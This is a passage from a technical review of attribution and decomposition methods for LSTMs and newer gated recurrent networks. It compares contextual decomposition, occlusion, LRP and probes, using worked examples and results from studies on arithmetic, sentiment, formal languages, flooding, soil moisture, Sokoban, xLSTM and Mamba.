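CD gives the first number a small negative score instead of 0.80. After step 1 the phrase part is −0.80, which is correct. At every later step, CD multiplies the old phrase part by the bias's share of the forget gate, σ(1) = 0.731. It then adds the phrase's share of the new candidate, multiplied by the bias's share of the input gate, σ(−1) = 0.269. Because the candidate depends on $-h_{t-1}$, the phrase's share of it is the old phrase part with its sign reversed. Each later step therefore multiplies the phrase part by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, regardless of how the other inputs affect the gates.

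In the network itself, the first number's contribution changes sign at step 3 because the second number opens the input gate and shuts the forget gate. CD treats this as a joint effect of the two numbers and puts it in the remainder. The second number's score has the right sign but is too small, and it would shrink further with each later distractor. Since the numbers appear at random positions in the test, this shrinkage would weaken the correlation even for a score with the right sign.

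The gates in this network are saturated, so the two explanations are compatible. The split is still exact, but CD attributes to the phrase only the effects that the biases and the phrase itself have on the gates. The default set of generalised contextual decomposition passes the phrase part through the whole gate and would give the correct scores of 0.80 and −0.60.

The sum of retained writes assigns +0.20 to the second number and nothing to the first. The network erased the first number from the cell at step 3, after copying it through the hidden state into the new write. The sum correctly shows that the final content entered the cell at step 3, but half of the information needed to compute that content came from step 1.

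Occlusion also fails in this example. Replacing a distractor with zeros leaves the gates at their resting values, so the cell loses more than half of its content and the distractor appears important. Arras and colleagues similarly suspect that occlusion fails because it creates unfamiliar inputs, since the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and may respond unreliably when one is missing.

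Addition is easier for CD because a network can solve it with gates that never change. If the biases alone keep the forget gate open and the input gate at a fixed value, the cell adds the top-row numbers, and CD attributes each one correctly.

Arras and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to order, since only subtraction requires the network to know which number came first. But the addition task also mixed positive and negative numbers, while the subtraction task used only positive ones. Distractors that are always positive can reliably push a gate in one direction, as in the example, but distractors of either sign cannot. Testing CD on the addition of positive numbers would help separate the effects of order and sign. Inspecting the 17 parameters of a few trained networks would show whether any work like the example network.

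### Deleting words from reviews

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on a larger network that classified reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It combined two LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and classified 46.3% of full sentences correctly.

They deleted one, two or three words from each sentence of at least ten words. If the network had classified the sentence correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they deleted the words with the lowest scores, which should raise accuracy. They rescaled the results so that deleting random words gives 0 and deleting words in the order chosen by occlusion (measured as a change in probability) gives 100.

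| Method | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, equal division | −3 | 3 |

For supporting words, CD did about as well as the best methods. The standard deviations for these results were as high as 16 points, so the gap between 92 and 97 means little. For opposing words, the standard deviations were below 5 points, so the gap between 36 and 49 is more meaningful.

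The gap between 36 and 100 exaggerates CD's weakness. Arras and colleagues note that a change in a class's probability depends on the scores of the other classes, while a change in its logit does not. Occlusion reaches only 50 when it uses the logit. CD and LRP also explain the logit, so 50 is a fairer comparison for them than 100.

The deletion and subtraction tests give conflicting results for other methods as well as CD. Occlusion did best on the deletion test, but on the subtraction test it put only a quarter of its scores on the two numbers that mattered. Gradient times input was nearly perfect on subtraction but much weaker on deletion. Occlusion calculates almost exactly what the deletion test measures, which is how the network's output changes when a word is missing. The subtraction test instead measures how each number contributed to the answer.

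The deletion test is also less strict, because it uses only the ranking of the words. If a method made every score in a sentence ten times too small, the test would still delete the same words. In the subtraction test, a wrong sign or an error that varies from sequence to sequence lowers the correlation.

Most reviews also resemble addition more than subtraction, in that order matters less. Murdoch and colleagues' regression on the Treebank ignores word order, yet its accuracy was only four points below their LSTM's. If "superb" usually helps the positive class wherever it appears, a method can handle order badly and still choose good words to delete. CD's score of 92 is therefore good evidence that it can find influential words in typical reviews, but weak evidence that it can handle sentences whose meaning depends on order.

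Arras and colleagues consider passing the subtraction test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. That seems right for a method meant to explain how a memory combines old and new information. It seems less clearly right for a method meant only to find a few influential words, since occlusion fails the test but is still the best method for choosing which words to delete.

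### When the gates carry the information

Passing the subtraction test doesn't guarantee success on larger networks either. In a follow-up chapter, Arras and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the signal-takes-all rule's results get worse on both arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that the larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers, whereas in the one-unit networks the candidate value has to carry them. They add that this can also happen in the addition task if all the numbers are positive.

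Suppose a cell's bias fixes its candidate value at 0.9 and its input gate is σ(−1 + n), where n is the number. The cell then writes 0.405 when n is 0.8 and 0.361 when n is 0.6, so it does store information about the number. But the signal-takes-all rule gives the number no credit, because all the credit goes to the candidate, which depends only on its bias. CD gives the number 0.163 when n is 0.8 and 0.119 when n is 0.6, because it credits a phrase with the product of the phrase's share of the gate and the bias's share of the candidate. CD would therefore do better than the signal-takes-all rule in this cell, although its failure on subtraction also involved the gates.

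Another experiment in the chapter shows the same weakness of the signal-takes-all rule in a trained network. An agent moves along a line and picks up coins, but the coins earn a reward only if the agent has already collected a moneybag. An LSTM without forget or output gates reads the whole episode and predicts the final reward. The current input affects only the candidate value, and the input gate depends only on the hidden state.

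The signal-takes-all rule gave the moneybag no credit because the moneybag acted only through a gate. The network had stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate whenever a coin appeared. Equal division and a rule that divides the credit in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal both detected the moneybag, though a little of the credit remained in the memory cell. Both rules had done badly on the subtraction task. The best rule for a product therefore depends on whether the network puts the information in the gate or in the signal.

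CD's formulas would put the product of the moneybag's share of the gate and a coin's share of the candidate in the interaction score of a phrase containing both events, and would not assign it to either event alone. This may describe the game better than giving all the credit to the coin, but there is no single correct division to compare it with, because the reward depends on a product of the two events. The game tests whether a method detects the moneybag's effect, but it can't show how much credit the moneybag should get.

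### Hand-built counters

In the arithmetic tests, we know what the network computes but not how. Hao's *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) removes this uncertainty by using networks with hand-set weights that perfectly classify strings of symbols according to formal rules. All five attribution methods that Hao tested, including LRP, failed to produce the expected explanations. Hao named CD as a method to test in future work.

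One design uses memory cells as counters. In a simplified example, "a" adds 0.5 to a cell, "b" subtracts 0.5, and the biases hold all the gates open. After the string "aabb", the cell is back at zero.

In Hao's tests, LRP produced a blank heatmap when a counter returned to zero, because LRP divides the output among the inputs and the output was zero. But the network had to count all four symbols to reach zero, and changing any of them would change the result.

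The retained writes for "aabb" are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. They also add up to zero, but they show that the symbols cancelled each other out. CD would give each symbol a contribution to the cell equal to its retained write, since the biases set the gates and each write depends only on the current symbol. If another "a" followed, the output would no longer be zero, and LRP would give all five symbols nonzero scores. LRP's blank heatmap for "aabb" therefore doesn't mean that the network ignored the symbols.

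In their follow-up chapter, Arras and colleagues propose to avoid cancellation by changing the LSTM so that the forget gate is always 1 and the candidate value is always positive. The memory can then only grow. This makes the contributions easier to explain, but it doesn't help with a standard LSTM that already uses cancellation.

### Memory kept by rewriting

Hao also built LSTMs that imitate finite automata. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. In Hao's network, the forget gate stays shut, so the network erases the cell at every step and writes the new state. The hidden state carries the old state forward.

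A simpler network of this kind can remember whether an "a" has appeared. Its forget gate is always 0, and its biases keep the input and output gates at 1. The candidate value is

$$
g_t = \tanh(10x_t + 10h_{t-1}),
$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for "a" and 0 for "b". Once "a" has appeared, the hidden state is high enough to make the next candidate value almost 1, whatever the symbol. The table shows what happens with the string "babb". Its last column is the phrase part of the cell when the phrase is "a".

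| Step | Symbol | Write | Cell after the step | Retained write at the end | CD phrase part of "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of retained writes attributes the whole memory to the last "b", although the cell would be empty if the string had contained only "b". The information came from the "a" and reached the last step through the hidden state. Some of Hao's heatmaps for the automaton network also gave a score only to the last symbol.

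In this example, the retention factor of "a" is already zero at the next step, yet the network can store the symbol for any number of steps. A high retention factor shows that a cell still holds what the network wrote to it, but the network may still have the information when the factor is low.

CD handles this network correctly, so rewriting the memory does not by itself make CD fail. CD succeeds here because it follows the phrase through the hidden state and the biases alone set the gates. In the subtraction example, the network also rewrote its memory, but the other inputs controlled the gates, and CD gave the first number the wrong sign.

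Saturation affects the other methods more severely here. After the "a", the candidate's input is about 7.6, where the slope of tanh is about one millionth, so gradient times input gives the "a" almost no credit. In the string "aba", either "a" is enough to produce the final state, so removing one changes nothing and occlusion gives both a score of zero. CD gives each "a" half of the cell's content, because it averages over the case where the other is absent.

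### Later tests with known rules

The closest later study to Hao's, Jumelet and Zuidema's *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), trained its networks instead of building them by hand. It used 20-unit LSTMs that had learned a formal language perfectly. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a "grey box", because its perfect accuracy gives good reason to think that it has learned the rule but doesn't show how it stores the information. They call a hand-built network like Hao's a "glass box".

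The tests evaluated methods that measure interactions between pairs of symbols. In one task, a string was valid if its first two symbols matched, so a good method should find the strongest interaction between those two. In another, the strings were nested brackets of two types, and a good method should find that each opening bracket interacts most with the bracket that closes it. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the right interaction highest, and random rankings score about 0.5.

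The results depended heavily on the baseline, meaning what replaced the removed symbols. A poor baseline can make a good method look bad, even when we know the rule the network has learned. On the matching task, a method that removes two symbols together and measures the change in output scored 0.49 when zeros replaced them and 1.00 when symbols from valid strings did. On the bracket task, the same method scored 0.684 with zeros and 1.000 when each removed bracket was replaced with one of the other type.

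CD also has a baseline, because it measures each input's effect on a gate as a change from σ(b). This resembles replacing inputs with zeros, which rarely gave the best results in these two tasks. The resemblance is a reason to test CD on such networks, but it doesn't show how CD would perform.

Jumelet and Zuidema left CD out because, they say, its extensions allow interactions only between neighbouring groups of symbols. But CD doesn't need this restriction, as INK Lab's copy of the code shows. One of the extensions that Jumelet and Zuidema cite, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, also computes interactions between words that have other words between them. With $h_A$ and $h_B$ as the phrase parts of the hidden state for two sets of words, it measures

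$$
\mathrm{DI}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}.
$$

The numerator is the size of CD's interaction between the two sets, and the denominator adjusts for the size of their joint phrase part.

The same paper applies CD to LSTMs trained on synthetic sequences in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol after a stretch of other symbols, much as "either" predicts "or". Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the effect of the opening symbol and study how the networks learned this long-range rule, not to check CD against it. The two parts that CD produced added up to the logits with an average relative error below 10⁻⁵. They warn that this figure doesn't cover errors in dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions, the kind of error CD made in the subtraction example.

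*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts CD to find circuits, the parts of a Transformer responsible for a particular behaviour. The test Hao proposed remains to be done. A useful version would include some automata whose gates depend only on the biases and others whose gates depend on the input, since CD's equations imply that it will do much better on the first kind.

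## Checking retained content by other means

We can check whether a cell holds what a decomposition attributes to it even when the correct explanation is unknown. One way is to remove the cell and see what the network can no longer do. Another is to compare the cell's content with something measured outside the network, such as soil moisture.

### Two cells that carry number

The most detailed evidence for language comes from the model that Jumelet and colleagues later analysed with generalised contextual decomposition. In "the boy near the cars greets", the model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular, despite the plural "cars" before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues looked for the cells responsible by setting the activations of the 1,300 units to zero one at a time and repeating the number-agreement task.

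Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, where guessing would give 50. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Whole model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
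| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 made little difference.

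Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the gates of both units. At the subject, the forget gate closes and clears the cell. The input gate opens only for a singular subject in unit 988 and only for a plural one in unit 776. From there to the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the cell keeps the subject's number, unaffected by the noun in between. The exception is the word right after the subject, where the input gate is still partly open. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, whose number depends on the second noun.

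The plots show curves rather than printed values, so the next table uses invented values that fit this description of unit 988.

| Word | Forget gate | Write | Retention factor up to "cars" | Retained write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| boy | 0.05 | −0.900 | 0.941 | −0.847 |
| near | 0.98 | −0.250 | 0.960 | −0.240 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
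| Total | | | | −1.064 |

The retained-write formula describes such a cell well, attributing most of the content to "boy" and almost none to "cars". It also implies that at least two steps contributed to the cell's value, which the plots alone do not make obvious. After a singular subject, the real cell holds a value below −1 just before the verb, but a single write always lies between −1 and 1 and can only shrink. The second write probably happened at the next word, "near", while the input gate was still partly open. "Near" has no grammatical number, so this write probably repeats information about "boy" that arrived through the hidden state. The formula would attribute it to the step at which the network read "near".

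### What removal adds, and what it misses

The network may not use the content of a write, even if the write is large and retained. Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, which shows that the network depends on this unit to choose the correct verb. The formula can't establish that dependence, but removing the unit doesn't show when the content entered the cell or which word it came from.

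A small drop in performance also doesn't show that a cell was empty. In "the boy greets", unit 988 should hold the subject's number just as it does in the longer sentences, but the network doesn't need it because other units also carry the number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all units except these two. It was correct for several words, then gave the opposite answer at the second noun because the other units had switched to that noun's number. They identified ten of these short-range units, and removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten (p < 0.01).

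The two long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units interfered. The observation was informal, but if it is right, a decomposition could correctly show that the cell retained the subject's number in a sentence the network got wrong.

The formula also doesn't explain what keeps the forget gate near 1. Lakretz and colleagues found a likely cause, unit 1150, whose activity rises at the subject and drops after the verb, even when another clause separates them. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and those to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their content and block new input. A retention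 factor takes the gate values as given, so it doesn't show this indirect influence. The evidence for unit 1150's role is weaker than the evidence for the number units, because it comes from the weights and from removing a whole group of syntax-related units, not unit 1150 alone.

Setting a unit to zero also has problems. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that this kind of removal can show that a unit is necessary but not that it is sufficient, and that problems with using zero as the replacement value have cast some doubt on older studies. Zero is not a neutral value for unit 988, because the unit's input gate stays shut after a plural subject and its normal value there should be close to zero. Removing the unit after a singular subject therefore makes it look as it would after a plural one, while unit 776 still does not indicate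 a plural. The network may rarely encounter this combination between a subject and its verb.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also produce behaviour that the network's normal mechanism would not.

Removing a unit can also change how the rest of the network behaves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their song because it also disrupts circuits downstream, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In artificial networks, later parts can partly compensate for a removed component, and how much they compensate varies between inputs. The 33-point loss from removing unit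 988 is therefore good evidence that the unit matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the number information the unit holds.

### Floods and the age of the rain

River flooding allows a different kind of check, because hydrologists already know roughly how long a catchment (the area of land that drains into a river) stores water. Heavy rain can cause a flood within days, while snow may lie for months before it melts and causes one. An LSTM that predicts both kinds of flood needs information about recent weather and about weather from months earlier.

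In *Uncovering Flooding Mechanisms Across the Contiguous United States Through Interpretive Deep Learning*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs to predict river flow in 160 American catchments and examined 20,908 flow peaks. They first applied expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, to find which past weather drove each predicted peak. The peaks fell into three groups, driven by recent rainfall (60.9%), older rainfall (29.0%) and snowmelt (10.1%). A single type dominated in 70.7% of the catchments, and the geographical pattern fitted the catchments' locations and climates.

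They used additive decomposition only afterward, to examine what the networks kept in memory before each type of flood. The memory still held part of the information from earlier days before floods caused by snowmelt or older rainfall, but only recent information before floods caused by recent rainfall.

The retained-write formula should give this result if the networks store information about the weather in their cells. With a forget gate of 0.99, a cell keeps 40% of what it received 90 days before the flood, compared with less than 0.01% for a gate of 0.90. The result could have been different, because a river model that rewrote its memory at every step, like Hao's automata, could predict snowmelt floods correctly with retention factors near zero. The decomposition therefore adds some evidence that these networks keep information about old weather in place, at least in part.

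The check against geography tests the flood types, which come from expected gradients, and not the decomposition. The decomposition is supported by its agreement with those types. Both methods explain the same networks, so they could agree even if the networks had learned something wrong about rivers. That is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about floods, though not much of one for judging whether the decomposition describes the memory.

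The flood types seem fairly robust. Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, applied the same framework to about a thousand European catchments, with ten LSTMs for each, and found three similar types among 53,968 annual peaks. They used integrated gradients and did not decompose the memory, so their study supports the American flood types but not the findings about what the memory holds.

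### Soil moisture and snow in the cell state

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) compared an LSTM's memory directly with stores of water. They trained one LSTM with 64 memory cells to predict the flow of 669 British rivers from a year of daily weather and fixed facts about each catchment. The training data contained no soil moisture or snow depth.

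They then fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates some quantity from the network's internal values. For a quantity $s$, such as soil moisture, the estimate on day $T$ is

$$\hat s_T = w \cdot c_T + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each memory cell. The same weights had to work for all the catchments. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of land conditions from weather data. The median correlation between the estimate and the target was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest.

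Lees and colleagues used two controls to test whether these correlations were specific to the place and time. In one, the probe estimated a catchment's soil moisture from another catchment's memory. In the other, they shifted the memory by 180 days. The original correlations they give for this comparison are higher than their main results for three of the four soil layers, with the largest difference in the deepest.

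| Soil layer | Original | Another catchment's memory | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Most of the correlation remains when the memory comes from the wrong catchment, because soils across Britain get wet and dry out at similar times. The drop of 0.14 to 0.16 is the evidence that the memory tracks a particular catchment. Neither control tests whether a running total of recent rain, without any LSTM, would do as well. This is a serious possibility because soil moisture is roughly such a total, and ERA5-Land also calculates soil moisture from the weather.

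For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where snow makes up more than 5% of precipitation. The probe therefore explains about 71% of the variance, the square of the correlation, rather than the 84% that Lees and colleagues report. They found no signal when they fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, because so few of them get much snow.

The soil probe followed changes over time but missed how wet each catchment was on average. A nonlinear probe did better. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) found a similar contrast in a network designed so that each cell state is an amount of stored water. In the snowy watershed it studied, the cell states rose and fell with satellite-based soil moisture, but the locations of the wettest areas differed substantially between the two. Some of the difference may come from the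 satellite product, which is less reliable over frozen ground.

Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, found that the internal states of river-flow LSTMs change with the software environment, while the predictions remain robust. Lees and colleagues report that their results held up with a different random starting point. Both findings can be right, because two networks may store soil moisture in different combinations of cells, and a probe fitted separately to each can still find it. But a claim that a particular cell is "the snow cell" may then hold only for one trained copy of the network.

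A probe and a decomposition answer different questions. The probe finds what the memory correlates with, and the decomposition finds when the content arrived. Because the probe is linear and reads the cell state directly, we can combine them exactly:

$$\hat s_T = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e_{t,T}.$$

Each term is the part of the soil-moisture estimate that entered the memory on day $t$. No tanh is applied, so the order of addition doesn't matter. If the probe gives a weight of 0.5 to the cell from the earlier three-step example and has a bias of 0.1, the estimate is 0.409, which is, up to rounding, the sum of 0.1 from the bias and 0.171, −0.013 and 0.150 from the three steps. Lees and colleagues did not do this calculation, which would show whether the probe's soil moisture fades as fast as real soil dries.

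### From reading a memory to changing it

Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses what the probe reads. An LSTM could store soil moisture as a by-product and predict river flow from something else. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a case in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many features of a puzzle from its internal state, but removing the directions the probes had found showed that the network did not especially depend on them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick features that fail when researchers intervene on them. Lees and colleagues used such a penalty, but they did not alter the cells to see whether the predicted flow changed.

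Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took this extra step with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network uses convolutional LSTM layers, which keep a separate set of 32 memory cells for each square of the board. The researchers trained probes on a square's cells to predict whether the player would next step onto that square and from which direction, and where a box on it would next go. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, a kind of control that the soil-moisture study lacks.

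They then added the probes' weight vectors to the cell state to make the network plan a longer route than it normally would. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table shows how often, in per cent, the network solved the level by the longer route.

| Layer | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
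|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors worked much better than the untrained ones, so the network does respond to the content that the probes read. The untrained vectors still changed the player's route in roughly 30% of attempts, with large differences between probes, so a similar success rate with trained vectors would not have been evidence of such a response. An edit can also succeed through a normally inactive pathway, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, although researchers disagree about how common this is.

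Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same type of network and found that they didn't need probes, because many individual channels stood for a planned move in one direction. A channel is one memory unit repeated across all the squares. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included cases where it was.

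### Erasing only what is old

Taufeeque and colleagues also used a form of removal that comes closer to testing retained content. They set only a channel's previous value to zero and let the network compute the new value as usual, instead of holding the channel at zero. The channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer carry anything forward. This also kept its values closer to those that occurred in training.

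They had sorted the network's 96 channels into 59 that seemed to hold the plan and 37 that did not. Erasing the old content of the 59 plan channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the old content of 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

This resembles deleting the older terms of the sum in the retained-write formula and keeping the newest. In the three-step example, it would delete 0.342 and −0.025 and leave 0.300. Holding the cell at zero, as in the whole-unit tests, would delete all three.

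The formula would allow a more precise test: subtracting the retained write of a single step and letting the network continue. At the last step, this adds no new information, because removing 0.342 from the cell lowers its tanh by 0.281, exactly the score the 2017 method gives this write when adding it last. Earlier in the sequence, the subtraction would also change later gates and writes. The difference between the actual change in the final memory and the change predicted from the forget gates alone would measure this indirect influence.

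## The same decomposition in newer gated networks

In a standard LSTM, earlier words affect what the network writes to memory at later steps, and because of the final tanh, there is no single way to divide the output among those writes. Several newer recurrent networks avoid both problems within a single layer. Their gates and candidate values depend only on the layer's current input, and they read the memory without a tanh. So the layer's output is an exact weighted sum of its past inputs, and the weights form a table much like a Transformer's attention matrix.

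### One layer as a table of weights

Take one memory cell, and let $u_t$ be the candidate value at step $t$, which depends only on the layer's input at that step. If the layer reads the cell as $y_T = o_T c_T$, unrolling the cell equation gives

$$
y_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} M_{T,t}\,u_t, \qquad M_{T,t} = o_T\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) i_t .
$$

The weight $M_{T,t}$ is the retention factor multiplied by the input gate at the write step and the output gate at the read step. In the three-step example, let the candidates be 0.9, −0.1 and 0.6, the input gates 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the output gates all 1.

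| Reading after | Weight on step 1 | Weight on step 2 | Weight on step 3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |
| step 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.634 |
| step 3 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.617 |

Multiplying the last row by the candidates gives 0.342, −0.025 and 0.300, the same retained writes as before. No tanh follows, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

The weights still depend on the text, so the table shows what the reading consists of, but not how it would change if a word were different.

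Stacking layers lets earlier words affect later writes again, as in the simplified LSTMs of Levy and colleagues. In "not good", a second layer's table could still attribute a write of −0.544 entirely to the position of "good". Multiplying the tables of successive layers traces content back to the words but ignores the first layer's effect on the second layer's gates.

### xLSTM

*xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the LSTM to compete with Transformers as a large language model. It proposed two kinds of memory. The sLSTM keeps the connections from the hidden state to the gates and candidate value, while the mLSTM drops them so that training can process all steps in parallel.

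Both replace the sigmoid in the input gate with an exponential, which has no upper limit. A standard LSTM struggles to replace a stored value when it finds a better one, and a very large input gate lets the new value outweigh the old. To keep the output in a reasonable range, the sLSTM divides the cell by a normaliser $n_t$, which adds up the gates without the candidates:

$$
c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t}.
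$$

With $R_t$ as the retention factor of step $t$, unrolling both sums gives

$$
h_T = o_T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t\, i_t}{\sum_{s} R_s\, i_s}\; g_t .
$$

Apart from the output gate, the hidden state is now a weighted average of the candidates, and a write's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Suppose the first candidate is −0.75 with an input gate of 1, and the second is 0.9 with an input gate of $e^3$, or about 20. With the forget gate at 1, the cell keeps all of the first write, but that write has only 4.7% of the total weight. The average is 0.822, of which the first write contributes −0.036. Removing the first write would raise the average to 0.9, a change of 0.078, because the second write would then have all the weight.

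Forgetting also works differently, because the forget gate scales the cell and the normaliser equally and so doesn't change their ratio by itself. With the gate values from "dull start but superb ending", the ratio is −0.659 before "but". At "but", the cell loses 80% of its content, yet the ratio only moves to −0.409, and it would stay at −0.659 if the input gate there were 0 instead of 0.10. Forgetting mainly gives later writes more influence on the ratio.

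The forget gate can be exponential too, in which case a retained write can grow. To prevent overflow, the program also rescales the cell and normaliser by a factor that changes from step to step. Beck and colleagues prove that the rescaling leaves the output unchanged, but stored cell values from different steps are not directly comparable because of it.

The sLSTM's weighted average is exact, but the hidden state still affects each candidate, so the reversal in "not good" can happen within a single layer. The mLSTM avoids this. Its memory is a matrix that stores pairs of lists, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and a query $q_T$ retrieves the values whose keys resemble it:

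$$
C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad
C_T q_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\, i_t\,(k_t^\top q_T)\, v_t .
$$

The layer divides this result by the absolute value of the sum of the weights, or by 1 if that absolute value is less than 1, and then applies the output gate. Each retained write is now a matrix, and its effect also depends on how well its key matches the query. The next table uses invented numbers and shows one coordinate of the value.

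| Step | Retention factor | Input gate | Key–query match | Share of weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 4 | 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.72 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.5% | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |

The memory holds all of the third write, but this query retrieves none of it. A different query could retrieve it at the next step, so a low contribution to one output doesn't mean the memory has lost the content.

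Beck and colleagues compute a table of retention factors as part of the mLSTM's parallel training, so the decomposition is already part of the model's computation. However, the mLSTM block also contains a convolution, which mixes neighbouring inputs. Some xLSTM models combine mLSTM and sLSTM blocks, for instance 42 mLSTM and 6 sLSTM. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) describes a language model built on the mLSTM.

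Dropping the hidden-state connections makes attribution easier, but it may leave a network unable to do some tasks. Beck and colleagues argue that a network needs these connections for state tracking, such as following the value of a variable through a program.

### Extending the table to a whole block

Most tests of this kind of decomposition use Mamba, a recurrent network whose coefficients for keeping, writing and reading depend on the current input. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the table of weights from Mamba's memory to most of the surrounding block. They write the block as a product of matrices, one each for the convolution, the activation function, the memory and the output gate:

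$$
y = \underbrace{W}_{\text{gate}}\;\underbrace{M}_{\text{memory}}\;\underbrace{Z}_{\text{activation}}\;\underbrace{K}_{\text{convolution}}\;x .
$$

The decomposition works for the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$ because $\sigma(x)$ can serve as a weight on $x$. Similar tables were derived for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent designs, with biases ignored.

They tested the tables by using them in existing attribution methods for image classifiers and hiding between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels. Hiding the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, while hiding the least relevant first should lower it slowly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve and the share of pixels the method correctly assigned to the object or background, both as percentages.

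| Attribution | Most relevant hidden first (lower is better) | Least relevant hidden first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, memory only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| Mamba, whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |

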